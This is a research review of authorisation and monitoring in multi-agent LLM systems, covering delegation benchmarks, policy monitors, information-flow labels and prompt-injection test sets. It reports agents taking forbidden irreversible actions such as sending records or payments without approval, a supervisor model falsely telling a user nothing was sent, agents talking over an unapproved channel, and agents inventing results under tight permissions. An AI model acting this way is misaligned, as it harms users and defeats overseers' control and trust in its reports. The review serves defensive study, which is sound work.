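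The condition about correct tests is the hardest to meet, since no program can fully test an instruction such as "be careful with this data". Li and colleagues would formalise only the limits that determine whether a critical action may go ahead, and leave the rest to written policy and human review. They would reserve the full procedure for actions such as outside disclosures, deletions and delegation, because checking every step would make the system too slow.

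They also want to use these records in training. An agent that breaks a mandatory limit would not compete with compliant agents on the quality of its result, so a better answer could never make up for the violation.

### What the replay measured

Li and colleagues tried a reduced version on 4,979 recorded agent runs from AgentLeak, a test set about privacy. Their software went through each recorded message, memory entry and final answer and removed content that the policy prohibited. The table gives the share of runs with a leak:

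| | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Filter on the final answer only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Check on all three | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The second row follows from the design, since a filter on the final answer can't reduce leaks in messages it doesn't check. The more useful finding is that agents leaked to each other in over two-thirds of runs but leaked in the final answer in about a quarter, so someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the leaks.

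In a second test, Li and colleagues compared rules for what to remove. The strictest rule removed every forbidden item but kept none of the information the final answer was supposed to contain. Rules that varied by field kept all of that information, with forbidden exposure at 1.7%.

The agents in these recordings had already finished, so none of them had to work from a censored message. A matcher might fail or find another way to proceed if the software removed something it needed. The replay also covered only information flow and logging, so it provides no evidence that signed rules survive delegation.

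### MasDrift

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests delegation directly, using a benchmark of 600 harmless office tasks in eight fields, including finance, health care and law. The benchmark contains no attackers or planted instructions. Each task combines work the agents should do with actions the user has reserved, and the agents have tools for both. The average task has 4.3 required steps, 3.2 reserved actions and 11.4 tools. Nearly all the reserved actions are irreversible.

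One of the finance tasks closely resembles the invoice job. The agents compare pending payments with purchase orders and delivery records, flag anomalies and draft a batch of payments. Until the user approves, the agents may not make payments, send payment confirmations, change a payment's status or post to the ledger.

Xu and colleagues compared a single agent with two ways of organising a team. In a peer network, any agent can pass the task to any other, and there is no overall supervisor. In a supervisor tree, each supervisor has two agents under it and delegates to them one at a time, with workers at the bottom. These are averages for five models without any defence:

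| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer network | 2 | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Peer network | 4 | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| Peer network | 8 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| Tree, one level of supervisors | 3 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Tree, two levels | 7 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Tree, three levels | 15 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Giving the agents specialised roles changed little. The third level of supervisors added half a point of completion and eight points of unauthorised actions.

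Fixed rules in code produced both sets of figures. A task counted as complete only if every required step succeeded, and a reserved tool call counted as a violation if it took effect. A separate model classified whether the limit had weakened or disappeared in the handoffs. In a sample of 132 runs, it agreed with human labels 91% of the time and found 83% of the losses.

Team size can't explain the difference, because eight peers did no worse than two. But deeper trees make more tool calls, so they have more chances to break a rule. With GPT-5.4 Nano, a small, cheap model, calls per task rose from 16 in the one-level tree to 73 in the three-level tree. About 0.7% of calls were unauthorised in both, so the extra calls account for the whole increase in unauthorised calls. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the unauthorised share rose from about 0.25% to 1.4%, which extra calls alone can't explain.

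The agents' instructions also differed. Xu and colleagues told the workers in trees to use all relevant tools and finish their part end to end, and told supervisors to call any tool that was still useful before answering. The peers had no such instructions. The extra instructions may have raised both completion and violations in the trees, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a supervisor.

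### Where the limit disappeared

Of the losses that the judging model found, 88% happened at the first handoff. Even in three-level trees, the figure was 72%. Xu and colleagues conclude that deeper trees don't lose the limit more often, but place more agents beyond the point where it is lost.

That explanation fits some models better than others. Gemini's three-level tree took unauthorised actions in 23% of tasks, but the judge found a lost limit in only 1%. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the figures were 15.3% and 2.7%. Unless the judge missed many losses, most of these agents broke limits that their handoffs still contained. The loss counts for Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash differ widely between the paper's own tables, so they don't show whether the explanation fits those models. Better handoffs would not have prevented violations by agents that had already been given the limit, but a check on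 the action could stop these violations too.

Xu and colleagues state that they ran all 600 tasks in every condition, for a total of 90,000 runs. But the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 tasks per condition. The appendix supports this, because 715 losses at a rate of 44.69% imply 1,600 runs, or 200 for each of eight team arrangements. The token totals also match 200 tasks, and they show that Gemini's three-level tree ran on only 200 too. The stated total is therefore at least 4,000 runs too high. Sol's violation rate of 1.0% in the three-level tree represents two tasks, too few for a precise estimate.

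### A strong lead with weak workers

Companies can save money by having an expensive model plan the work and cheaper models carry it out. Xu and colleagues tested this with Sol as the top supervisor and Nano in every other position:

| Tree | Sol throughout: limit lost / violated | Sol lead, Nano below: limit lost / violated | Nano throughout: limit lost / violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 63.5% / 0.0% | 57.0% / 2.7% | 1.0% / 6.0% |
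| Two levels | 37.0% / 1.5% | 37.5% / 32.0% | 1.5% / 7.7% |
| Three levels | 50.5% / 1.0% | 67.5% / 39.5% | 2.7% / 15.3% |

In trees with two or three levels, the mixed team did much worse than a team using only the weaker model. Xu and colleagues explain that Sol often drops the limit when it restates a task. Workers running on Sol hold back anyway, but Nano workers follow the message they receive. Testing Sol alone would not reveal either problem.

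In the one-level tree, the limit disappeared in 57% of tasks but the Nano workers overstepped in only 2.7%, which complicates this account. Overstepping rose sharply once Nano also filled the middle supervising positions, so these supervisors probably matter as much as the lead's omissions.

In one published example, a school asked for a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted a nurse to review it before anyone sent it. Sol passed on this limit correctly, but a Nano supervisor then forwarded an empty message to two workers, who both worked out the task for themselves and sent the record to the school. In the other half of the tree, the message included the limit, and the agents stopped at a draft. Sol finally told the user, wrongly, that nothing had been sent.

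In another example, the lead, Sol, wrote about 1,700 characters on how to prepare a doctor's note and asked for it to be clearly marked for signature, but never mentioned that nobody could send it before the doctor had signed. Three workers each sent the note to the referring doctor, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside system. Xu and colleagues see the same pattern in a July 2026 incident in which a coding agent's worker deleted most of a user's home directory.

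### One policy, two defences

Xu and colleagues built two defences, Source and Chain, which start from the same policy. A separate model reads the user's request and the list of tools and writes one rule per tool. Each rule has a scope and a stage, which is "now", "after approval" or "never". For the invoice task, three of the rules might be:

| Tool | Scope | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| read_invoices | The 40 invoices | Now |
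| email_supplier | Questions about discrepancies, to addresses on file | Now |
| issue_payment | Payments in the approved batch | After approval |

When an agent calls a tool, the monitor scores the call 0 for scope if it fits, 1 if this is unclear and 2 if it doesn't fit. The stages score 0, 1 and 2 in the order above. The monitor uses the higher score to decide the outcome, allowing the call at 0, asking the user at 1 and refusing at 2. Paying an invoice from the batch scores 0 for scope and 1 for stage, so the monitor asks the officer. An email telling a supplier that payment is on its way scores 2 for scope, so the monitor refuses it.

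Source keeps this policy outside the agents and checks every call against it, so handoffs can't change the policy, even if every agent along the way no longer has the limit in its context.

Chain passes the policy down the tree and narrows it at each handoff:

1. A model receives the sender's policy, the worker's task and role, and the list of tools. It doesn't see the user's request.
2. It proposes further restrictions for the worker.
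3. Ordinary code adds them to the existing ones and discards anything that would widen the policy.
4. The monitor tests the worker's calls against the narrowed policy.

The results cover all eight team arrangements, including the peer networks:

| Models | Completed: no defence | Completed: Source | Completed: Chain | Violations: no defence | Violations: Source | Violations: Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
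| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.0% | 94.7% | 87.5% | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 94.9% | 93.0% | 65.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 90.0% | 91.2% | 85.1% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.5% | 80.4% | 73.1% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.7% | 93.5% | 86.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Sol lead, Nano below | 94.2% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Chain stopped every violation except in 0.2% of tasks with Gemini. But it also blocked 54.5% of the calls that tasks required with Qwen, and it reduced completion by 36.3 points in the mixed team. Source never blocked more than 3.5% of required calls or reduced completion by more than 4.5 points.

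### When the user says no

The tests overstate the violations left under Source because no users took part, and a program approved every confirmation the monitor asked for. When Xu and colleagues reanalysed the recorded runs, treating every confirmation as a refusal, violations under Source fell to 0.1% or less for every set of models. Completion fell by at most another 1.1 points, except with Sol, where it fell by 5.8 because more of the monitor's questions were about work the task required.

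A real officer would approve some requests and refuse others, so completion would probably fall between the two figures. It might even be higher than in the replay, because a live agent could try something else after a refusal.

Source probably reduced violations in the main runs partly because agents read the limit and didn't try to break it, much as restoring the blocker worked for Sun and colleagues. Approvals were automatic, so the monitor could stop only the calls it refused outright. But the defended agents also had the policy in their prompts, and the handoff template had headings for the authorisation limits that the defence could fill in. Under Source, the share of Sol's runs with a lost limit dropped from 44.7% to 1.1%. The experiment can't separate the effect of agents seeing the limit from the effect of the monitor.

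### Goals are harder to check than limits

Agents can also stray from the user's aim without breaking any limit. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, call this goal drift and define it as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal. In their team example, a verifier keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough because its job is to reject anything doubtful. In the invoice task, a checker could likewise keep sending correct rows back to the matchers until the 30 minutes ran out.

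Their remedy is a steering agent that sees the overall goal and the handoffs. It can add a note to a message or send it back for another attempt. They tested it on a team of five agents that searched for information to answer questions, with answers scored out of 100.

An untrained steering agent that stepped in at every handoff lowered the average score by 7.14 points and raised the number of agent turns from 9.2 to 24.1 per question. After training on the outcomes of its interventions, it raised the score by 5.34 points and used 11.9 turns per question. Most of the gain came from questions that required several pieces of evidence, and scores fell on two of the three sets of simpler questions.

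Comparing work with the original request therefore helps only if the checker judges well. Source's task was easier because every MasDrift request stated its limits explicitly. Source's accuracy was 97.7% to 99.2%, with required and reserved calls weighted equally. Nobody has shown that it would do as well with a request that leaves its limits unstated, such as "sort out the supplier payments".

### The reply from defenders of narrowing

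Defenders of narrowing can point out that the undefended workers in MasDrift held the tools that the user had reserved. In the invoice plan, no worker has `issue_payment`, so the drafter can't pay anyone even if every message leaves out the approval rule. The 19.8% violation rate comes from workers whose tools weren't narrowed, so it is weak evidence about the narrowing rule itself.

Chain did apply that rule, and the code enforced it almost perfectly. The failures came from the model that chose the restrictions. It hadn't seen the user's request, so it had to guess what each worker would need, and it often allowed too little. The experiment is good evidence against leaving this choice to a model that hasn't seen the request, but it doesn't test grants written by people or ordinary software.

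Chain also goes beyond the narrowing rule by keeping the restrictions from every branch when branches come back together. If Matcher A may read only invoices 1 to 20 and Matcher B only 21 to 40, the combined policy permits no invoices. Under the narrowing rule alone, the supervisor keeps its own grant, whatever it gives the matchers.

Defenders also reply that drift affects prose, and that a grant need not be written as prose. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent that delegates signs the narrower grant. Before allowing an action, the system traces the worker's grant back to the original, checking each signature, each narrowing and whether anyone has cancelled a grant. A supervisor's careless description of the task therefore doesn't change the grant. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the grant must contain the actual limits, since a monitor can't precisely test a label such as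 "payments". It cites a system that checked 5,400 generated chains in about 0.22 milliseconds per handoff.

*DelegateGuard* uses templates to set the original grant for known kinds of work, so it doesn't rely on a model for that step. A new outside destination needs the user's confirmation or a company rule, and data without a label can't leave the system. This works for a monthly invoice run but is harder for a request nobody anticipated. Narrowing and Source also still share a weakness, because if the first reading of the request is wrong, every later check will be wrong too.

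Experiments by Ma and colleagues offer some support for carrying permissions along the chain. In one workflow, an agent passed a person's question to a specialist agent with wider access to company records. Restricted information reached someone without permission to see it in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but it never did. After the handoff was changed to carry the person's own permissions, none of 20 runs leaked restricted information, and all of them still answered the question. With so few runs and only one model, the true leak rate could still be above 10%.

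The strongest argument for keeping narrow sub-contracts is that Source gives every worker the authority of the whole request. The officer's request allows emails to suppliers, so Source would let a matcher send one. If an invoice contained a planted instruction, the matcher could act on it. MasDrift excluded attacks, so it could not measure this risk.

### Using both checks

A monitor can require each action to fit both the worker's sub-contract and the original request. Matcher A then can't email a supplier, because its sub-contract doesn't allow it, even though the request allows such emails elsewhere in the job. The checker has the email tool and the supplier's address, but it can't announce a payment that nobody has approved, because that wouldn't fit the original request.

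Muruaga describes a check of this kind. Whoever starts the session declares its purpose in advance, including which resources and types of action are permitted and anything prohibited. No model may infer or rewrite the declaration during the work. The declaration must fall within the authority already granted, so it can only restrict the agents further. Muruaga also allows softer settings that log actions that don't match the declaration and let them through, but these settings would not stop an irreversible payment.

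Declaring everything in advance is harder when agents decide each step as they go. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a check for that case. As the chain of tool calls grows, the controller updates the authorisation each step inherits and tests whether the next step would permit more than it inherits.

The drawback of using both checks is that the monitor blocks everything that either one would block. Adding Source to Chain would therefore not have recovered any of the required calls that Chain blocked. The sub-contracts have to be broad enough for the work, which favours simple grants of tools and records over detailed restrictions that a model writes at each handoff.

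The two checks can also show who should handle a refusal. If Matcher B's replacement needs an order outside its sub-contract but within the officer's request, the supervisor can issue a wider sub-contract. If the action falls outside the request, only the officer can allow it. Each handoff should still include the officer's limits word for word, so workers can plan within them and don't waste their budgets on calls the monitor will refuse.

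## The case for limits on combined effects

A monitor that applies both checks still evaluates one action at a time. Supporters of limits on combined effects argue that permitted actions can have a combined effect that nobody permitted, even when every worker's contract is correct. In the case of the missing €12,000, the matchers' contracts together left out something the officer wanted. Workers can also pass information along until it reaches someone who shouldn't have it.

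### A note in a shared file

Suppose the supervisor gives the workers a shared notes file so that they don't repeat each other's work. Matcher A sees that two invoices from different suppliers list the same bank account for payment. This could be fraud, but the rows have no field for it, so Matcher A writes the invoice numbers and the account number in the file. The checker reads the note and emails one of the suppliers to ask why its invoice lists the other supplier's account number.

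The officer allowed the agents to share bank details only with the finance team, so the email breaks the global contract. But Matcher A's contract lets it read invoices and write notes, and the checker's contract lets it read notes and ask suppliers about discrepancies. The checker's contract doesn't mention bank details because the supervisor assumed it would never see any. A monitor comparing the email with the original request would find a question about a discrepancy going to an address on file, and would catch the problem only if it recognised the account number in the text.

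Quoting the officer's limits in every handoff would help, because the checker would probably also recognise an account number. Other combinations are harder to spot. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), one agent contributes 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. Only the complete code needs protection, so neither of the first two agents has a reason to guard its digits.

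*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight models in workflows where each agent knew only its own department's policies. In risky cases, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a policy 13.8% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 97.5%. Most violations occurred when an agent used data from another department without knowing that department's policies. The tools returned no information about policies, so the rates apply to systems where data arrives without the rules that govern it.

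This can happen without bad intentions. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that agents with separate goals often did each other favours that bypassed the intended workflow, using only actions they were allowed to take. Some of these favours harmed a team that wasn't present.

### Six ceilings

Muruaga's remedy is an account of the whole session, kept by software outside the agents. It records the chain of delegation, the types of action the agents have taken and how much of six ceilings they have used. The ceilings can only fall from one handoff to the next. Here is how each would apply to the checker's email:

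| Ceiling | What it limits | Would it stop the email? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The number of handoffs | No, since the checker is within the limit |
| Reach | The total of damage scores for the resources that agents touch | Only if it also stopped ordinary supplier emails |
| Irreversible effects | Actions nobody can undo | Only if it also stopped ordinary supplier emails |
| Sensitivity | The most sensitive class of data an agent may handle | Only if the note still counts as bank details |
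| Cross-domain combination | Combining things from areas that should stay apart | Unclear |
| Cost | Computing expense | No |

The ceiling on cross-domain combination seems like the right one, but Muruaga doesn't explain how software should measure it. The ceilings on reach and irreversible effects can't single out this email because they depend on the kind of action, not its text. For example, one illustrative table gives any external email a damage score of 0.78 out of 1. The sensitivity ceiling could be lower for the checker than for the matchers, but the monitor would have to know that the note contained bank details.

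### Banned combinations

A separate list of banned combinations could stop the email. The monitor records the types of action that all the agents in a session have taken, and refuses any action that would complete a banned combination. The simplest bans cover pairs of actions, and others cover three or more in a fixed order.

A ban on the pair "read bank details" and "send outside" would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the checker from emailing anyone after a matcher had opened an invoice. Muruaga lifts the ban on a pair if the session's declared purpose explicitly authorises both types of action. The officer's task needs both, so the ban would probably be lifted and the leak could happen again.

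The declared purpose can't lift a ban on a longer sequence. The list could therefore include "read bank details, write to the shared file, send outside", which would stop the checker's email. It would also stop every later email to a supplier, even if the note was only a reminder about a date, because the history records types of action but not their content. In the invoice task, it would be simpler not to give the workers a shared file.

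Muruaga proves that the bans prevent every forbidden outcome if each outcome requires at least one combination on the list, the list stays fixed during the session, and the monitor handles requests one at a time. Without the last condition, two workers could each pass the check before either action entered the history, much as two workers can overspend a shared balance.

### What Muruaga measured

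Muruaga tested the whole system, including its check against the declared purpose, on public sets of attacks. The tests assumed that the model obeys the attacker. In AgentDojo, for instance, the software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

| Test set | Type of attack | No defence | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
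| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The remaining attacks in the direct-harm row each used a single permitted action, so there was no combination to ban. The check against the declared purpose provided most of the protection against destruction and manipulation. It failed mainly when the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event.

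The zeros partly follow from the set-up, because a ban that matches the steps of an attack will always stop it. They also depend on whoever writes the list thinking of every combination: when Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent list, 39.9% of the attempts to steal data succeeded. These test sets also use single agents. In 99 further scenarios with chains of two to eight handoffs, every decision was correct, but Muruaga wrote those scenarios too.

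The monitor checked 99% of actions in under a quarter of a millisecond each. Blocked work was a bigger problem than this delay. In AgentDojo runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the monitor refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those requests. On banking tasks, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0%, or to 58.8% with approvals.

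The history also resets with each session. If a matcher leaves an account number in a file that remains until next month's invoice run, the monitor won't connect it to that month's emails.

A session-wide account works best when the limited quantity is easy to add up. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave agents a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the total had a limit. An agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, and in 20 when a guard compared each action with the purpose of the task. A guard that kept a running total prevented every breach and blocked none of 120 legitimate runs. An agent running on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

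### Authorising effects instead of tools

*Access Control for Agentic AI* argues for describing authority by its consequences. Permission to call `email_supplier` does not specify what the email will reveal, and a tool can start forwarding data to another company under the same name. The proposed grants therefore list effects, each consisting of an action, the resource it concerns, the recipients and, where relevant, an amount.

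Each tool comes with an effect contract, a signed list of everything a call could cause, including effects on third parties. Let κ(c) be the list for a particular call c, and C the effects that the worker's grant allows. The monitor permits the call only if

κ(c) ⊆ C.

The checker's grant might allow it to disclose a discrepancy in a row to the supplier named in that row. But the email it tries to send would also disclose bank details to a supplier, so the monitor would block it. If the tool's owner can't provide a list of effects that depends on the recipient and the content, the monitor has to treat the call as if it could cause any of the tool's possible effects, and will usually block it.

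The paper proves that delegation cannot amplify authority, meaning that no worker in the tree can have permission for an effect that the original grant does not permit. The proof is much like the one for narrowing. A sub-grant may still add duties, earlier expiry dates and restrictions on which sources can fill in details such as a recipient.

Listing effects instead of tools changes which combinations the theorem rules out. A list of tools for the invoice task has to include both `read_invoices` and `email_supplier`, so using one after the other stays within the original grant. A list of effects can include reading bank details and asking suppliers about discrepancies but omit disclosing bank details to suppliers. The theorem then rules out that disclosure by any worker, even if several contribute to it.

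Like the narrowing proof, this one assumes that nobody can forge a grant and that nothing bypasses the monitor. It also assumes that every monitor along the way can evaluate the grant's limits and that the effect contracts are complete. The theorem covers only what the monitor permits, so an effect missing from a tool's contract can still happen. To limit amounts, such as the number of purchases, the paper uses a shared ledger, as the budget designs do.

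Complete effect contracts will probably be hard to get. For services run by other companies, the paper proposes assembling them from the provider's descriptions, analysis of the code and observed behaviour, any of which can miss something. The paper specifies the model but does not test it in use.

Some effects also depend on how others respond. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, studied competing agents on shared infrastructure. An agent could hinder a rival by misreporting how serious its own incident was, even when the system kept each agent to its own resources. An effect contract for updating an incident report would have to cover the work that other people postpone because of the report.

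### Finding the channel before work starts

A designer can look for dangerous combinations before any agent runs. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read. Two agents that can message each other directly have arrows in both directions, because even a reply can carry a planted instruction.

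An agent's effective autonomy includes what it can do itself and what any downstream agent can do. Matcher A has no email tool, but it can write to the shared file, which the checker can read, so its effective autonomy includes emailing suppliers.

Parisel then tests the graph for three problems:

- An agent influences another agent and can also approve that agent's access to something.
- An agent influences the agent that approves its own requests.
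- A chain of influence connects two areas that company policy keeps apart.

If the policy keeps bank details apart from outside correspondence, the third test flags the shared file. The designer can then remove the file, change the permissions or redesign the workflow, and rerun the tests.

The graph leaves out arrows that score below a threshold, which the company chooses. For a shared file, the score is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The distance between two resources is

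F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest part of the company's hierarchy that contains both, and F is between 1 and 2 depending on their sensitivity. If the notes and the rows are both in an accounts-payable folder at depth 2, the score is at most 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06. Parisel's worked example uses a threshold of about 0.22, which would leave out the arrow and miss the leak. The checker's email tool doesn't raise the score, because sending isn't reading. A threshold of zero would keep the arrow.

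A threshold of zero also produces more false alarms. The checker reads the matchers' rows as well as the notes, so the test would flag the original invoice plan even without the shared file. The graph shows which agents can write and read a resource, but not that a row holds only fixed fields. Parisel presents the results as a reason to review a design, not as proof of a leak. The example used to illustrate the method is an invented company of ten agents.

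### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control tracks the data itself. Each piece of data carries a label that restricts where it may go, and anything derived from several pieces takes on the restrictions of all of them. The idea dates from the 1970s. In the bank-details case it would work like this:

1. The invoice service attaches the label "finance team only" to the bank details.
2. Matcher A reads an invoice, so everything it writes from then on carries the label.
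3. The note in the shared file therefore has the label too.
4. The checker reads the note, and its own output takes on the label.
5. The checker tries to email a supplier. The supplier isn't in the finance team, so the monitor blocks the email.

The checker doesn't have to recognise the account number or know the officer's rule. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a system of this kind for teams of agents, software copies the labels whenever agents exchange messages or retrieve stored data. A label stays in place until an explicit rule for releasing the data applies, even if a model explains why the data seems harmless.

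Labels don't solve the access-code example. If neither 12 nor 34 has a label, the joined code has none either, so somebody would have to write a separate rule for it.

### What labels cost

The second step applies to everything Matcher A writes, including its 20 rows. Once the checker has read them, it can't email any supplier, even about a difference of a few cents. This spread of restrictions to harmless data is called label creep.

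The usual remedy is declassification, in which an authorised program removes a label under stated conditions. For the invoice task, a program could check that a row contains only numbers and codes from fixed lists, with no room for an account number, and then release it to the checker. The notes file would keep its label because it holds free text. If the program's rule is too loose, however, it can remove the label from data that still contains bank details.

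In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how far the design of a team can limit label creep before declassification becomes necessary. They simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls without a language model. Some calls introduced sensitive data, and any agent that received the data kept the label for the rest of the task. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under the label, since a monitor might have to block them.

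In a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, with five working agents, passing everything through a central agent added about five percentage points to the loss compared with direct links between the agents that needed each other's results. A hierarchy of managers added about four points. The central agent picks up the label from one agent and passes it on to others that never needed the sensitive data.

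The supervisor in the invoice plan is a hub of this kind if it reads every result. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. A worker's result comes back in a sealed wrapper with its label, and the supervisor's own label rises only if it opens the wrapper. The supervisor can forward Matcher A's rows unopened and still be allowed to write to anyone. But it can't check rows it hasn't opened, so ordinary software has to check them.

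Finer labels could also reduce the spread. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that an agent browsing the web could label each passage with the site it came from. But a language model processes all the text in its context together, so if Matcher A has read one invoice with bank details and one without, nobody can be sure which of them influenced a given sentence.

### Leaks with nothing to follow

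An agent can also reveal something without passing on any of the data. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers ten o'clock if a busy period is an ordinary meeting, but eleven if the same period is a confidential job interview. Both times are free and each reply is acceptable on its own, but the choice between them depends on information the assistant is not allowed to reveal.

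Their proof shows that no monitor can catch this from a single run without false alarms. The rule is that two runs with the same permitted information must produce the same disclosure, so a violation can only be seen by comparing two runs. Any single run could be acceptable, so a monitor that never flags an acceptable run can't flag any run, however capable its underlying model is.

As expected, nine language models tested as monitors caught the leak more often when they saw both runs together. When they judged the assistant's actions one at a time, eight never blocked the leak in 30 trials. The ninth blocked it in three, but it also blocked one of 30 harmless cases. When the models saw both runs, eight caught the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17 of 30 trials.

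Strict labels stop this kind of leak, but only by blocking nearly everything the assistant sends after it has read the private calendar. To detect the leak without these false alarms, a designer must compare several runs, which is easier in an audit than during live work. A designer can also prevent the leak by giving the agent that writes the reply only the list of free times, so it has no secret that could affect its choice.

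### Fewer channels between workers

Designers who prefer simple systems reply that separate workers with few shared channels need far fewer of these controls. The original invoice plan has no shared notes file, so if the rows can't contain an account number, the checker can't email one, even if no monitor tracks the session.

The simulations by Gregory and colleagues partly support this view. Splitting the same task among more agents reduced the loss from labels, because each agent's separate context limited how far a label could spread. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents, much as the invoice plan leaves the invoices to the matchers, reduced the loss further. But even the best arrangement had some loss, so separation alone wasn't enough.

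Where the channels run matters more than how many there are. Linking every agent directly to every other reduced the spread of labels, but 20 agents linked this way have 190 connections to monitor. Sending everything through a supervisor takes only 20 connections, but labels then spread through the supervisor. The best arrangement in the simulations had direct links only where one agent needed another's result. The invoice plan needs three such links, one from each of the two matchers to the checker and one from the checker to the drafter.

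This reply depends on the designer knowing every channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through a message board nobody had approved, so designers should test whether agents are actually isolated. For the invoice task, the designer could put a made-up account number on a practice invoice and search for it in the checker's context, the stored files and the outgoing emails. If it turns up anywhere the matchers weren't supposed to reach, the designer missed a channel.

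## Can supervisor models write tight sub-contracts?

Every control described so far depends on someone choosing good limits, because a monitor enforces bad ones just as strictly. In MasDrift, for example, restrictions written by a model blocked much of the work that tasks required. Several research teams have measured how well supervisor models choose these limits.

### Too much access and too little

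A sub-contract can grant a worker things it doesn't need and also omit things it does. Let G be the set of permissions the supervisor grants and N the set the worker needs. Then

precision = |G ∩ N| / |G|
recall = |G ∩ N| / |N|

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the worker needed. Recall is the share of needed permissions that the supervisor granted. Matcher A needs two tools, `read_invoices` and `read_orders`, so four possible grants would score like this:

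| Tools granted to Matcher A | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| read_invoices, read_orders | 100% | 100% |
| Everything except issue_payment | 40% | 100% |
| read_invoices | 100% | 50% |
| read_invoices, email_supplier | 50% | 50% |

Low precision gives a misled worker more to misuse, and low recall can stop the work. The third grant has perfect precision, even though Matcher A couldn't do its job with it. Scoring only precision would therefore give that grant the top score, and it can also reward a supervisor for removing any tool it is unsure about.

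A worker without the access it needs may not fail quickly either. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security policies. Under the strict policies, agents tended to run out of time or return wrong solutions instead of stopping early. A matcher without `read_orders` could likewise use up its 60,000 tokens looking for another way to get the orders, or invent them.

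The same team checked whether each task was still possible by replaying a known correct solution under the strictest policy. A company could similarly test a sub-contract's recall by replaying last month's invoice run under this month's limits.

### Twelve supervisors with the same workers

*CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as supervisors in 41 invented scenarios from law, medicine, engineering, business and science. The scenarios contain 258 tasks, and some files change partway through. The supervisor writes each worker's instructions and chooses its model, tools and files.

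The supervisor can read only text and open only part of the workspace, so it has to delegate the rest. Every supervisor directs the same workers, which run on two fairly small Gemma 4 models, so that differences in the results come from the supervisors. A program checks the finished work with a pass-or-fail test, and no model acts as a judge.

The composite score multiplies the share of tasks completed by the average of four measures:

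- Tool precision is the share of a worker's granted tool types that it used.
- Workspace precision is the share of its granted files that it opened.
- Read-only compliance is whether a worker with a read-only job went without tools that change files.
- Modality choice is whether a worker on an image or audio model actually opened files of that kind.

For Claude Fable 5, the strongest supervisor in the test, this gives

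0.744 × (0.764 + 0.988 + 0.492 + 0.979) / 4 ≈ 0.600.

These are its results and those of four other supervisors, including the weakest:

| Supervisor | Tasks completed | Tool precision | Workspace precision | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 49.2% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 69.8% | 45.7% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 79.9% | 47.5% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 73.9% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
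| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5% | 22.4% | 11.7% | 15.3% |

No supervisor reached 50% workspace precision, so workers typically opened fewer than half the files they were allowed to open. Every supervisor except GLM-4.7-Flash scored at least 92% on read-only compliance and modality choice, the two measures with a simple rule.

The composite score is a poor measure of which supervisor writes the tightest contracts. Among the eleven stronger supervisors, the average of the four measures ranges only from about 0.76 to 0.81, so task completion mostly determines the ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash came second overall despite having the second-lowest tool precision of the eleven.

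Precision here also measures what a worker uses instead of what it needs. A worker raises its supervisor's score by opening every file in its folder, even irrelevant ones. A checker would lower the score if it never used `email_supplier` because this month's invoices were all correct, even though the officer would want it to have that tool.

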